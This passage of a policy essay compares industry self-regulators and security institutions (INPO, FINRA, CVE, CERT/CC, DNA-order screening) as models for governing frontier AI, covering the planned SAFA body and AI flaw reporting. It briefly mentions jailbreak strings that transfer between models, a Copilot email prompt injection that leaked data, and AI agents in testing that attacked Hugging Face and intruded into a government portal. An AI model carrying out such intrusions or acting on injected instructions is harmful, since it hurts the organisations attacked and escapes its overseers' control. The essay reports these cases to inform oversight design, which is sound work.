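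After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that the offshore oil industry set up an independent safety institute modelled on INPO. The commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute should not run it, because it was the industry's main lobbyist. In March 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

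The Center accredits the firms that audit its members' safety systems, and it collects and publishes data on incidents. The federal offshore regulator requires companies to have these audits. But the Center doesn't send teams from rival operators to inspect a rig for two weeks, or rank companies in front of their chief executives. No study seems to have isolated the Center's effect on accidents.

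The oil companies did have a shared interest in preventing accidents. After the explosion at BP's well, the government suspended deepwater drilling for months, which idled rigs belonging to companies that had done nothing wrong. But the suspension ended within the year, and companies could move their rigs to other countries. They also guarded their drilling technology from one another and had no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool. Shared fear after an accident can lead companies to found an organisation, but it fades too soon to keep one running.

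### How FINRA works

People who want a self-regulator for AI mostly cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor dates from 1939. Its members fund it. With few exceptions, a firm that deals in securities with the American public has to belong, so a firm that loses its membership goes out of business. FINRA's examiners are its own employees, not staff lent by rival brokers. They visit firms and inspect their books, and FINRA can fine firms and brokers, suspend them, or ban them from the industry.

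The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Since 1975 the SEC has also been able to change a self-regulator's rules itself. A broker who thinks a punishment is unfair can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three policy experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, include this supervision in their basic description of FINRA. It is the part of FINRA that would be hardest to copy without Congress.

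Even this arrangement has missed enormous frauds. Bernard Madoff ran a member firm for decades while stealing billions of dollars from clients. FINRA said it had no authority over the investment-advice business he used to commit the fraud. The SEC did have authority and had received detailed warnings, but its examiners also failed to find the fraud.

The five bodies differ most in what happens after somebody notices a problem.

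| Body | Who does the checking | What a bad performer faces | Who has legal power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and peers from other plants | Embarrassment before other chief executives and higher insurance costs | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| WANO | Mostly peers from other countries | Private criticism | National regulators, some of them weak |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Very little | Nobody enforced the codes |
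| Center for Offshore Safety | Outside audit firms | An obligation to correct what the audit found | The offshore regulator, which requires audits |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | A fine, suspension or ban | The SEC |

The stronger bodies inspect their members in person, and members lose something they value when the report is bad. A public authority can step in when that isn't enough. These features appear to matter more than whether the rules are mandatory, since nuclear operators take the rules of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) very seriously even though they are formally voluntary. It also seems to help if a separate organisation lobbies for the industry.

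Members must also have a continuing reason to care about one another's conduct, and law can create one. Saule Omarova's *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (2011) makes this argument about banks. The term "community of fate", borrowed from earlier work by Rees and Neil Gunningham, describes an industry whose members know they will succeed or fail together. Omarova thinks the financial industry lacks sufficient reason to guard against a general crisis and wants a new form of self-regulation that would make it responsible for preventing one. The Price-Anderson Act did something similar for nuclear operators by making each of them pay part of the damages from a serious accident at any plant.

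### What AI companies have built so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and by 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged, according to Lawfare. The Forum publishes advice on topics such as testing for dangerous abilities, supports safety research, and gives members a way to share information about threats. It can't inspect, rate or punish members. It resembles Responsible Care in its early years, though without as detailed a set of codes.

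In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for such groups from aviation and nuclear power, and make five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can make good use of the companies' own expertise and money. This was true in both industries, but both also had a powerful regulator throughout. The chemical and offshore oil industries give less reason for hope.

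In 2026 the discussion moved from voluntary cooperation to a body with more authority. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says that he proposed a federally supervised self-regulator in April and that Google adopted the structure in June in its plan for federal rules. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, presented a version of the idea to a much wider audience.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could afford leading experts and enough computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify.

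1. The body sets a group of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from.
2. Its developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
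4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling the model in the United States.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. He wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed great enough.

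The response was unusually warm. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful", Musk thought it was a good starting point, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who generally opposes regulation, saw merit in it. Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models with help from industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Fortune.

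The plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against a standards body. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia was also opposed. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

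### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

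Later that month the plan got a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to start it without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they appear not to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a set of rules.

SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. 李 reports that its planners have discussed candidates for the senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers. They have considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser. They had not yet contacted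 some of these candidates.

The planners haven't decided whether SAFA will test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. They also haven't decided who can join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

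The plan is modelled on FINRA, but it has no equivalent of the SEC, no legal duty to join and, so far, no penalties. INPO also began as a private body within months of a frightening event, which could be a reason for optimism, but it started with every nuclear utility in the country as a member and a regulator that could already close their plants.

The reported plan also doesn't cover the period when some of this year's failures occurred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and nearly all of them ran on an unreleased model, so a check in the last 30 days before release would have come too late. FINRA similarly said it missed Madoff's fraud because the fraud fell outside what it inspected.

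None of the published descriptions of SAFA includes peer inspection, which might be the best way to fill this gap. Without having to test the model, a visiting team could check whether test environments are properly sealed, whether anybody reads the alerts from monitoring tools, and who can stop an experiment at night. People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs from late May onwards, and experienced engineers from another developer, visiting in June, could have asked what OpenAI had done about those signs.

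AI developers would find such visits harder to accept than the power companies did, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A founder could reduce the risk of exposing those methods by limiting inspections to containment and monitoring, and by starting with inspectors who have left frontier developers or who do similar work at cloud and security companies. The founder would also need to bring the results to the chief executives, because a report that goes only to the head of a safety team can be ignored, as INPO's early reports on Peach Bottom were.

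It is uncertain how much AI developers suffer for one another's failures. Australia responded to OpenAI's intrusion into a government portal by planning rules that would cover all the most advanced developers, and British MPs drew on several companies' failures in their list of gaps. Shared punishment of this kind made power companies cooperate. But an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, and no law like the Price-Anderson Act makes it help pay for the damage.

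### Arguments over letting the industry police itself

The practical arguments for a self-regulator are speed and staffing. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also cites FINRA as an example of Congress creating a system that can keep pace with the industry it regulates. An industry-funded body can pay engineers market wages, which a government agency can't. This matters because most of the people needed to understand a newly released model are people frontier developers also want to hire.

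Critics reply that the companies would be judging their own work. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two attacks on the idea in September. In one of them, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) concedes that self-regulators might form part of a system of AI regulation, but argues from the history of finance that they can never be all of it. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* and wants AI developers' decisions to serve the public interest. Stan reports that Bill Gates also considers self-regulation insufficient.

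*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that any regulator can fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A supervised self-regulator would at least move some of that influence into a formal public process in which government and outsiders have a defined role. This is a good defence of a body like FINRA, but it doesn't help SAFA much, because SAFA as planned has no supervision and nobody has announced a public process for it.

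A related objection is that it is undemocratic for a few executives and officials to decide how much risk everyone should bear. Austin (2026) makes this objection in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, citing a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and wants any governing body to be representative, transparent and accountable. INPO would not meet the transparency requirement because it keeps its ratings secret, but that secrecy is part of why plant managers speak openly. A reasonable compromise would keep interviews and raw findings private but publish which companies had agreed to an inspection, when it took place, and whether they had fixed the serious problems.

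Rivals also worry about being shut out. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), the other Roosevelt Institute essay, warns that companies can use safety to keep out competitors, since a frightening enough risk will justify almost any barrier. Wilkins wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society. Some people close to the SAFA talks fear that open-source developers in particular will have little say in rules that may later bind them.

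Hassabis's framework answers part of this objection. It would exempt models from start-ups and universities that fall below the frontier, and give open-source developers seats on the board. But if the founding companies set the thresholds, they can decide which competitors must pay for tests and wait for approval. A rule requiring developers to withdraw models after release would also amount to a ban on publishing them, because a published model can't be withdrawn. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an industry body can also be too easy to join. If membership requires little and improves a company's image, the members may include those with the most to hide.

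The legal objections depend on whether the government is involved. American courts have long held that Congress may not hand regulatory power to a private body unless a public agency supervises it. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues that a body of this kind for frontier AI would have a constitutional problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on the same problem by the law professor Kevin Frazier. His paper starts from the premise that the government can't yet detect the risks or judge the developers' precautions by itself.

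Recent cases suggest that whether a private regulator is lawful depends on how much control its government supervisor has. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the private authority that Congress had created to regulate horse racing, because the supervising agency couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks, and another appeals court then upheld the revised law, although later rulings disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules itself. In 2024 a court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would need a supervisor with the authority and enough experts to rewrite its rules and review its refusals quickly.

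A private SAFA avoids this difficulty because it has no government power to misuse, but it runs into competition law. Rivals that agree to delay products or to shun a company that breaks their rules may be acting as a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation in AI, identifies competition law as the main legal limit on such bodies and recommends open procedures, a fair hearing for anyone accused and tight limits on what members share. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be the riskiest of SAFA's possible tasks if the companies tried it without the government. Inspections that cover only containment, with no exchange of prices or release dates, should be among the safest. The companies can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue.

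## Shared handling of security flaws and emergencies

Companies often warn rivals about a flaw, even rivals they would never allow to inspect them. People in computer security have depended on such warnings for almost four decades, and they built four institutions to handle them. Each solved a different practical problem: whom to call in an emergency, how to tell whether two people mean the same flaw, how competitors can warn one another, and how an outsider can report a flaw without risking a lawsuit.

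### Four problems and four institutions

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It copied itself far more often than Morris had intended and overloaded thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the network. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon worked out how to stop the worm but had trouble telling anyone, because many sites had disconnected from the network to keep it out and so had lost their email. That first night, a friend of Morris's posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through.

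Within weeks the American military's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up an emergency response team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It ran a 24-hour hotline, knew which experts to contact, and passed on warnings, but it had no authority over anyone. Other organisations and countries then set up similar teams. When another worm attacked NASA's network in 1989, the teams struggled to work together across time zones and languages. In 1990 several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 members. Existing members have to vouch for a new team, so members have some reason to trust an unfamiliar team that contacts them in an emergency.

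By the late 1990s every seller of security tools had its own names for flaws, so a customer with two tools couldn't easily tell whether they had found the same flaw or two different ones. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), by David Mann and Steven Christey of the nonprofit MITRE, proposed a public list that would give each flaw one number and a short description, and leave everything else to existing databases. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that September with 321 entries. MITRE now relies on a network of numbering authorities to assign most of the numbers, according to CERT-EU's *CVE*. Many of these authorities are software companies that number flaws in their own products.

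In 1998 President Clinton encouraged industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information-sharing centres. Financial companies opened one in 1999, and other industries followed. A bank under attack can send the details to the centre's analysts, who remove the bank's name and warn the other members. Warnings carry a colour code that shows how far recipients may pass them on. A 2015 law protects companies that share such information from some lawsuits, including those under competition law, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The electricity industry's centre belongs to the body that enforces the industry's reliability rules, so that body has to keep the centre's analysts apart from its enforcement staff. Otherwise companies would have the same reason to distrust the centre that pilots had to distrust the FAA.

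The fourth problem was that outsiders who found a flaw could either tell the company, which might ignore or threaten them, or publish immediately and help attackers. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a date for publication. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's flaw-hunting team allows 90. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and some pay for reports through bug bounties. Governments now encourage these practices. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) describes advice from American agencies and their Japanese, British and Dutch partners on running disclosure programmes.

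### One flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a student finds that an attacker can take over any program that uses a certain free image library to open a specially made image file. Hospitals use the library without knowing it, because it is part of the software their doctors use to view scans.

1. The student writes to one company that sells such software. Its disclosure policy gives an address and a promise not to sue. The company confirms the flaw and pays a bounty of $2,000.
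2. The company sees that the fault is in the library, which dozens of other products use. The two volunteers who maintain the library don't answer their email. CERT/CC tracks them down, privately warns every other maker it can identify, and sets a publication date.
3. A numbering authority reserves a CVE number. All the makers put it in their notices, so a hospital with five affected products knows that it has one flaw to deal with.
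4. On the agreed date the makers release their fixes and CERT/CC publishes a description. Hospitals' scanning tools look for the number and list the machines that need updating.
5. Nine days later somebody attacks a hospital that hasn't updated. The hospital reports the attack to the health industry's sharing centre, which warns the others that afternoon without naming it.

Some hospitals will take months to install the fix, and none of the four institutions can make them hurry.

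### How well it works

The best evidence concerns disclosure. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and a commercial database for *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Once a flaw became public, a company that hadn't yet fixed it became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Companies fixed severe flaws faster and responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. In a second study, Arora, Telang and others found that companies also released fixes faster when more companies shared the flaw, even if those companies were in different markets. One likely reason is that the first company to release a fix reveals the flaw to everyone.

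Disclosure can also do harm. In a 2006 study of attack data, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers studied the fix to learn what it repaired. Anyone slow to update was then worse off than before. Attackers can now use AI to study a fix, so the dangerous period probably starts sooner than it did in these data, which are about twenty years old.

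Bounties seem to be good value. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied the programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers and found that each cost less than $600,000 over three years, about as much as employing one security researcher. Outsiders reported roughly a quarter of the flaws that the two projects fixed.

The sharing centres' effect is harder to judge because most of their work is confidential. There is a good theoretical case for pooling information, since even specialists seem to see only a small part of attackers' activity. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading sellers of information about attackers and found that their data on the same 22 groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4%. But Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) pointed out that each member does best by using what others share and contributing nothing.

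The American government's automated scheme for sharing warnings, which is separate from the industry centres, has struggled to keep contributors. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the volume of shared warnings fell by 93%, partly because one large contributor had stopped sharing.

### CVE's one payer

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day, with no apparent plan to renew it. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* put the contract's value at $57.8 million. If the contract had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped adding flaws to the list and the website would eventually have closed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for CVE, compared its loss to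 "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once", according to eSecurity Planet. That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months.

The scare prompted others to make plans. Several members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the list and end its reliance on a single government. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own system of identifiers but also took on a larger role inside CVE. *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026) reports that 20 organisations that assign CVE numbers now answer to ENISA, eight of which previously answered to MITRE.

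CVE's funding now looks safer. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) from January record an assurance that funding would not abruptly end in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that CVE seemed to have become a protected item in CISA's budget. The claim about the budget comes from unnamed sources and Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation. Outsiders can't easily check it, because MITRE has repeatedly refused to show the contract even to a member of CVE's board.

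A law would give CVE firmer support. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

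Having one funder helped at first, because the list was free and rivals had no reason to build their own. It became dangerous once the whole world depended on the list. The safest arrangement is probably one list with several funders, since several lists would bring back the confusion that Mann and Christey set out to end. That confusion could still return, as CSO Online reports discussions about changing an EU law to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's. A founder who builds something similar for AI should find a second and third funder while the list is still small enough to do without.

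Secure funding also doesn't guarantee that CVE works well. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026, largely because AI is helping researchers find flaws faster. CISA published a plan for better records in September. Experts told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that they liked the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. One complained that it did nothing about the growing share of entries that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Without that information, the scanning in step 4 doesn't work automatically.

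### What AI developers share

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, under the Department of Homeland Security. It would pass warnings about threats to AI security among companies that run critical infrastructure. The plan gave no budget or opening date. Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse, uses AI to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown, though they say it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

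In March 2025 the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This is the closest thing AI has to the banks' centre, and rivals have at least settled the legal terms for doing so. But the agreement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, including most of those that publish their models openly. The Forum has also revealed little about how many warnings members exchange or what anyone does with them.

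Outsiders have difficulty reporting flaws in AI models partly because there are so many places to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has attacked the system or suffered harm. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Google's AI bounty programme defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three, and sent other complaints elsewhere. Many researchers who look for flaws in AI didn't know which of these systems existed.

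Recipients also don't normally pass reports on, although one flaw may affect several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of odd-looking text to defeat the safeguards of openly available models, and showed that the same strings also worked on some of the leading companies' closed models. Someone who finds a flaw like this has to fill in a separate form for each developer.

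Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a form, with six required questions, that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose, so a person who reports that a model produces them could break the law by attaching the evidence. The form gives advice on this risk, which only one of the 12 existing systems covered.

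A better reporting form helps only if somebody follows up on the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would label each report and route it to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. CERT/CC already accepts reports about any AI system, but few AI researchers seem to know this. A founder might achieve more by paying for AI specialists at CERT/CC than by starting a competing centre.

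### Why a model's flaw is harder to handle than a bug

Under CVE's rules, two bugs generally get separate numbers if a programmer could fix them separately. This works because a bug is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, can't be traced to particular lines. If the same trick works in Welsh, as a poem and as a fake legal document, nobody can look at the code to decide whether it is one flaw or three.

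CVE can still cover some flaws in products that use AI. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker use a malicious email to make it leak a company's data. But the flaw was in one product, and Microsoft could block the route the data took out.

Reproducing a model's flaw is also difficult. The same prompt can produce different answers each time, so a developer learns little from one harmless reply. If a prompt triggers the flaw 2% of the time, the developer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The result may also depend on the model's version, its settings, hidden instructions from the company that built the app, and which tools the model can use. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, how the user accessed it, and where the user was, but most forms collect only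 the model's name.

Developers can rarely fix a flaw in an AI model by changing a line of code. They can train the model further, but this may weaken the behaviour without removing it or make the model refuse innocent requests. They can add a filter, but a rephrased prompt may get past it. Nobody can say exactly when the flaw is gone, so a disclosure deadline is harder to set. AI developers do have an advantage over most software makers when a model runs on their own computers, because an improvement reaches every user immediately without any action on the user's part. If the model has been published, though, people can keep running the old copy forever.

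### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In 2026 AI developers also had to disclose serious flaws in other people's systems. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027.

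This broadly followed the pattern of coordinated disclosure, but the companies and the government had to improvise much of it. The public first heard on 2 December, when three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing" and describes how people, lacking clear information, feared that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

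Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published separate research on 30 November, about the mathematics behind the newer standards, and people mixed up the two findings. CVE numbers exist to prevent this kind of confusion. One for each finding would have let everyone say which they meant without revealing anything technical.

The obvious precedent is the response to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to fake websites. Kaminsky told a small group of experts, who met in secret at Microsoft. That July, many makers of affected products released fixes on the same day, with CERT/CC's help and under a single CVE number. The public knew which system was at fault and what to install. Kaminsky held back the details of the flaw to give people time to update, although the details leaked after 13 days.

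The cryptography case is harder in some ways because no single company maintains the mathematics, replacing it everywhere will take years, and naming the weak algorithm might tell attackers where to look, so a deadline of 45 or 90 days would make little sense. These difficulties are good reasons for secrecy about methods, but they don't explain why there was no agreed way to decide which outside experts to brief or who would speak for the government.

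*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that cryptographers should get briefings and be free to discuss them. It also argues that the civilian agency that sets the standards should speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian relays a Reuters report that the NSA has already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. If that is right, the next developer to find a cryptographic weakness has less reason to report it promptly. NASA's success in getting reports from pilots suggests that developers would report more to a recipient with no power over them.

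### Preparing for an AI emergency

AI developers still have something like the problem of 1988. OpenAI's warning about the Australian portal, for example, went to a public tip-off address and sat unread for a day and a half. A directory of people at developers, cloud companies and government agencies who answer at any hour would have helped. FIRST shows that teams from many countries will maintain something like this without a law requiring it, and a founder could start one cheaply.

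People who can reach each other quickly in an emergency still need to know what to do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and do little to prepare developers to work with others when prevention fails. The policies specify when a developer must add safeguards to its own model or hold it back. They don't cover what a cloud company, a rival and a government should each do if, for example, a model copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

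Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of such scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans. Mengesha supports this with experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know how much is enough, they stop cooperating, partly because each expects the others to hold back. Knowing the others' plans should make cooperation less risky.

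Mengesha accepts the main objection, that companies like to keep their options open and would have to pay for preparations that mostly benefit others. Mengesha would reward good plans with advantages such as eligibility for government contracts, or make companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised. Both would need a willing government. Companies could also file vague plans that their lawyers had worded to limit legal risk.

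A rehearsal needs no new authority and is harder to fake. A founder could invite the security staff of two developers, a cloud company and a government institute to work through one scenario by telephone, using the contact numbers and powers they actually have. In an afternoon, they would learn whether the cloud company was waiting for a developer's permission to shut down a machine that the developer assumed was already off.

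## Screening of orders and customers

Screening is meant to prevent deliberate misuse by refusing people what they would need for it. It involves checking a request and the person making it at a point that most users must pass through. For example, a pharmacist who gets a prescription for morphine reads it and confirms who it is for, but doesn't visit the patient's home to see what happens to the tablets.

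A supplier can check thousands of customers remotely, but the checks only work if those customers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Inspectors who visit users' premises learn much more, but they have to know where every user works, and each visit takes time. Biosecurity started with inspections and now uses both methods.

### From Asilomar to mail-order DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. More dangerous work would need a better-sealed laboratory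 and bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and a few experiments would have to wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Research institutions set up biosafety committees to review experiments and check the precautions. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. They dealt only with accidents, because Asilomar's organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Screening orders would have achieved little at the time, since researchers mostly made the DNA in their own laboratories.

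By the early 2000s companies were making DNA to order. In 2002 scientists in New York state showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and purchased DNA, without a sample of the virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one early supplier, Blue Heron Biotech, then tried out software that compared orders with the genomes of listed pathogens, and a member of staff followed up any match.

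In 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report a suspicious order. They also hoped to prevent badly drafted laws. A 2004 American law against making the smallpox virus defined it so broadly that the definition arguably included the virus used in the vaccine, and suppliers feared committing a serious crime by accident. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

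A dispute over cost followed. A separate association of German companies drafted a code under which a human expert would examine each order's closest match. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a set list. Critics objected that it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew it within months. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which adopted a common protocol much like the German code. Under the protocol, a member

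1. compares every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public genetic databases,
2. has an expert review any worrying match and accept the order, ask the customer for more information, or refuse,
3. checks customers' names against official lists, and asks anyone ordering a regulated sequence what it is for, and
4. keeps the records for eight years.

The American government published similar guidance in 2010, also voluntary, and in 2023 widened it to cover resellers, laboratories and the makers of DNA-printing machines. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened. A new administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, days after it was due to take effect.

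### How founders filled one of the gaps

The founders of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) identified a gap before deciding what kind of body should fill it. They worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that aims to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In 2018 they wrote a paper on the problems the consortium's protocol hadn't solved. As NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* explains, each company still ran its own screening, which took up a growing share of its spending as DNA got cheaper. Most countries didn't require screening, and many had no authority that suppliers could report suspicious orders to.

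NTI proposed a shared, regularly updated way to screen orders and customers that any supplier worldwide could use. It left open whether an existing organisation, a new one or a network should run it. A working group convened with the World Economic Forum backed the idea. Its report, summarised in NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, added that a shared system would let new suppliers screen from the start.

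The founders first built the tool, the Common Mechanism, which is free and open source. NTI and the World Economic Forum brought together experts from industry, universities, government and civil society to develop it, and NTI's staff worked on the software.

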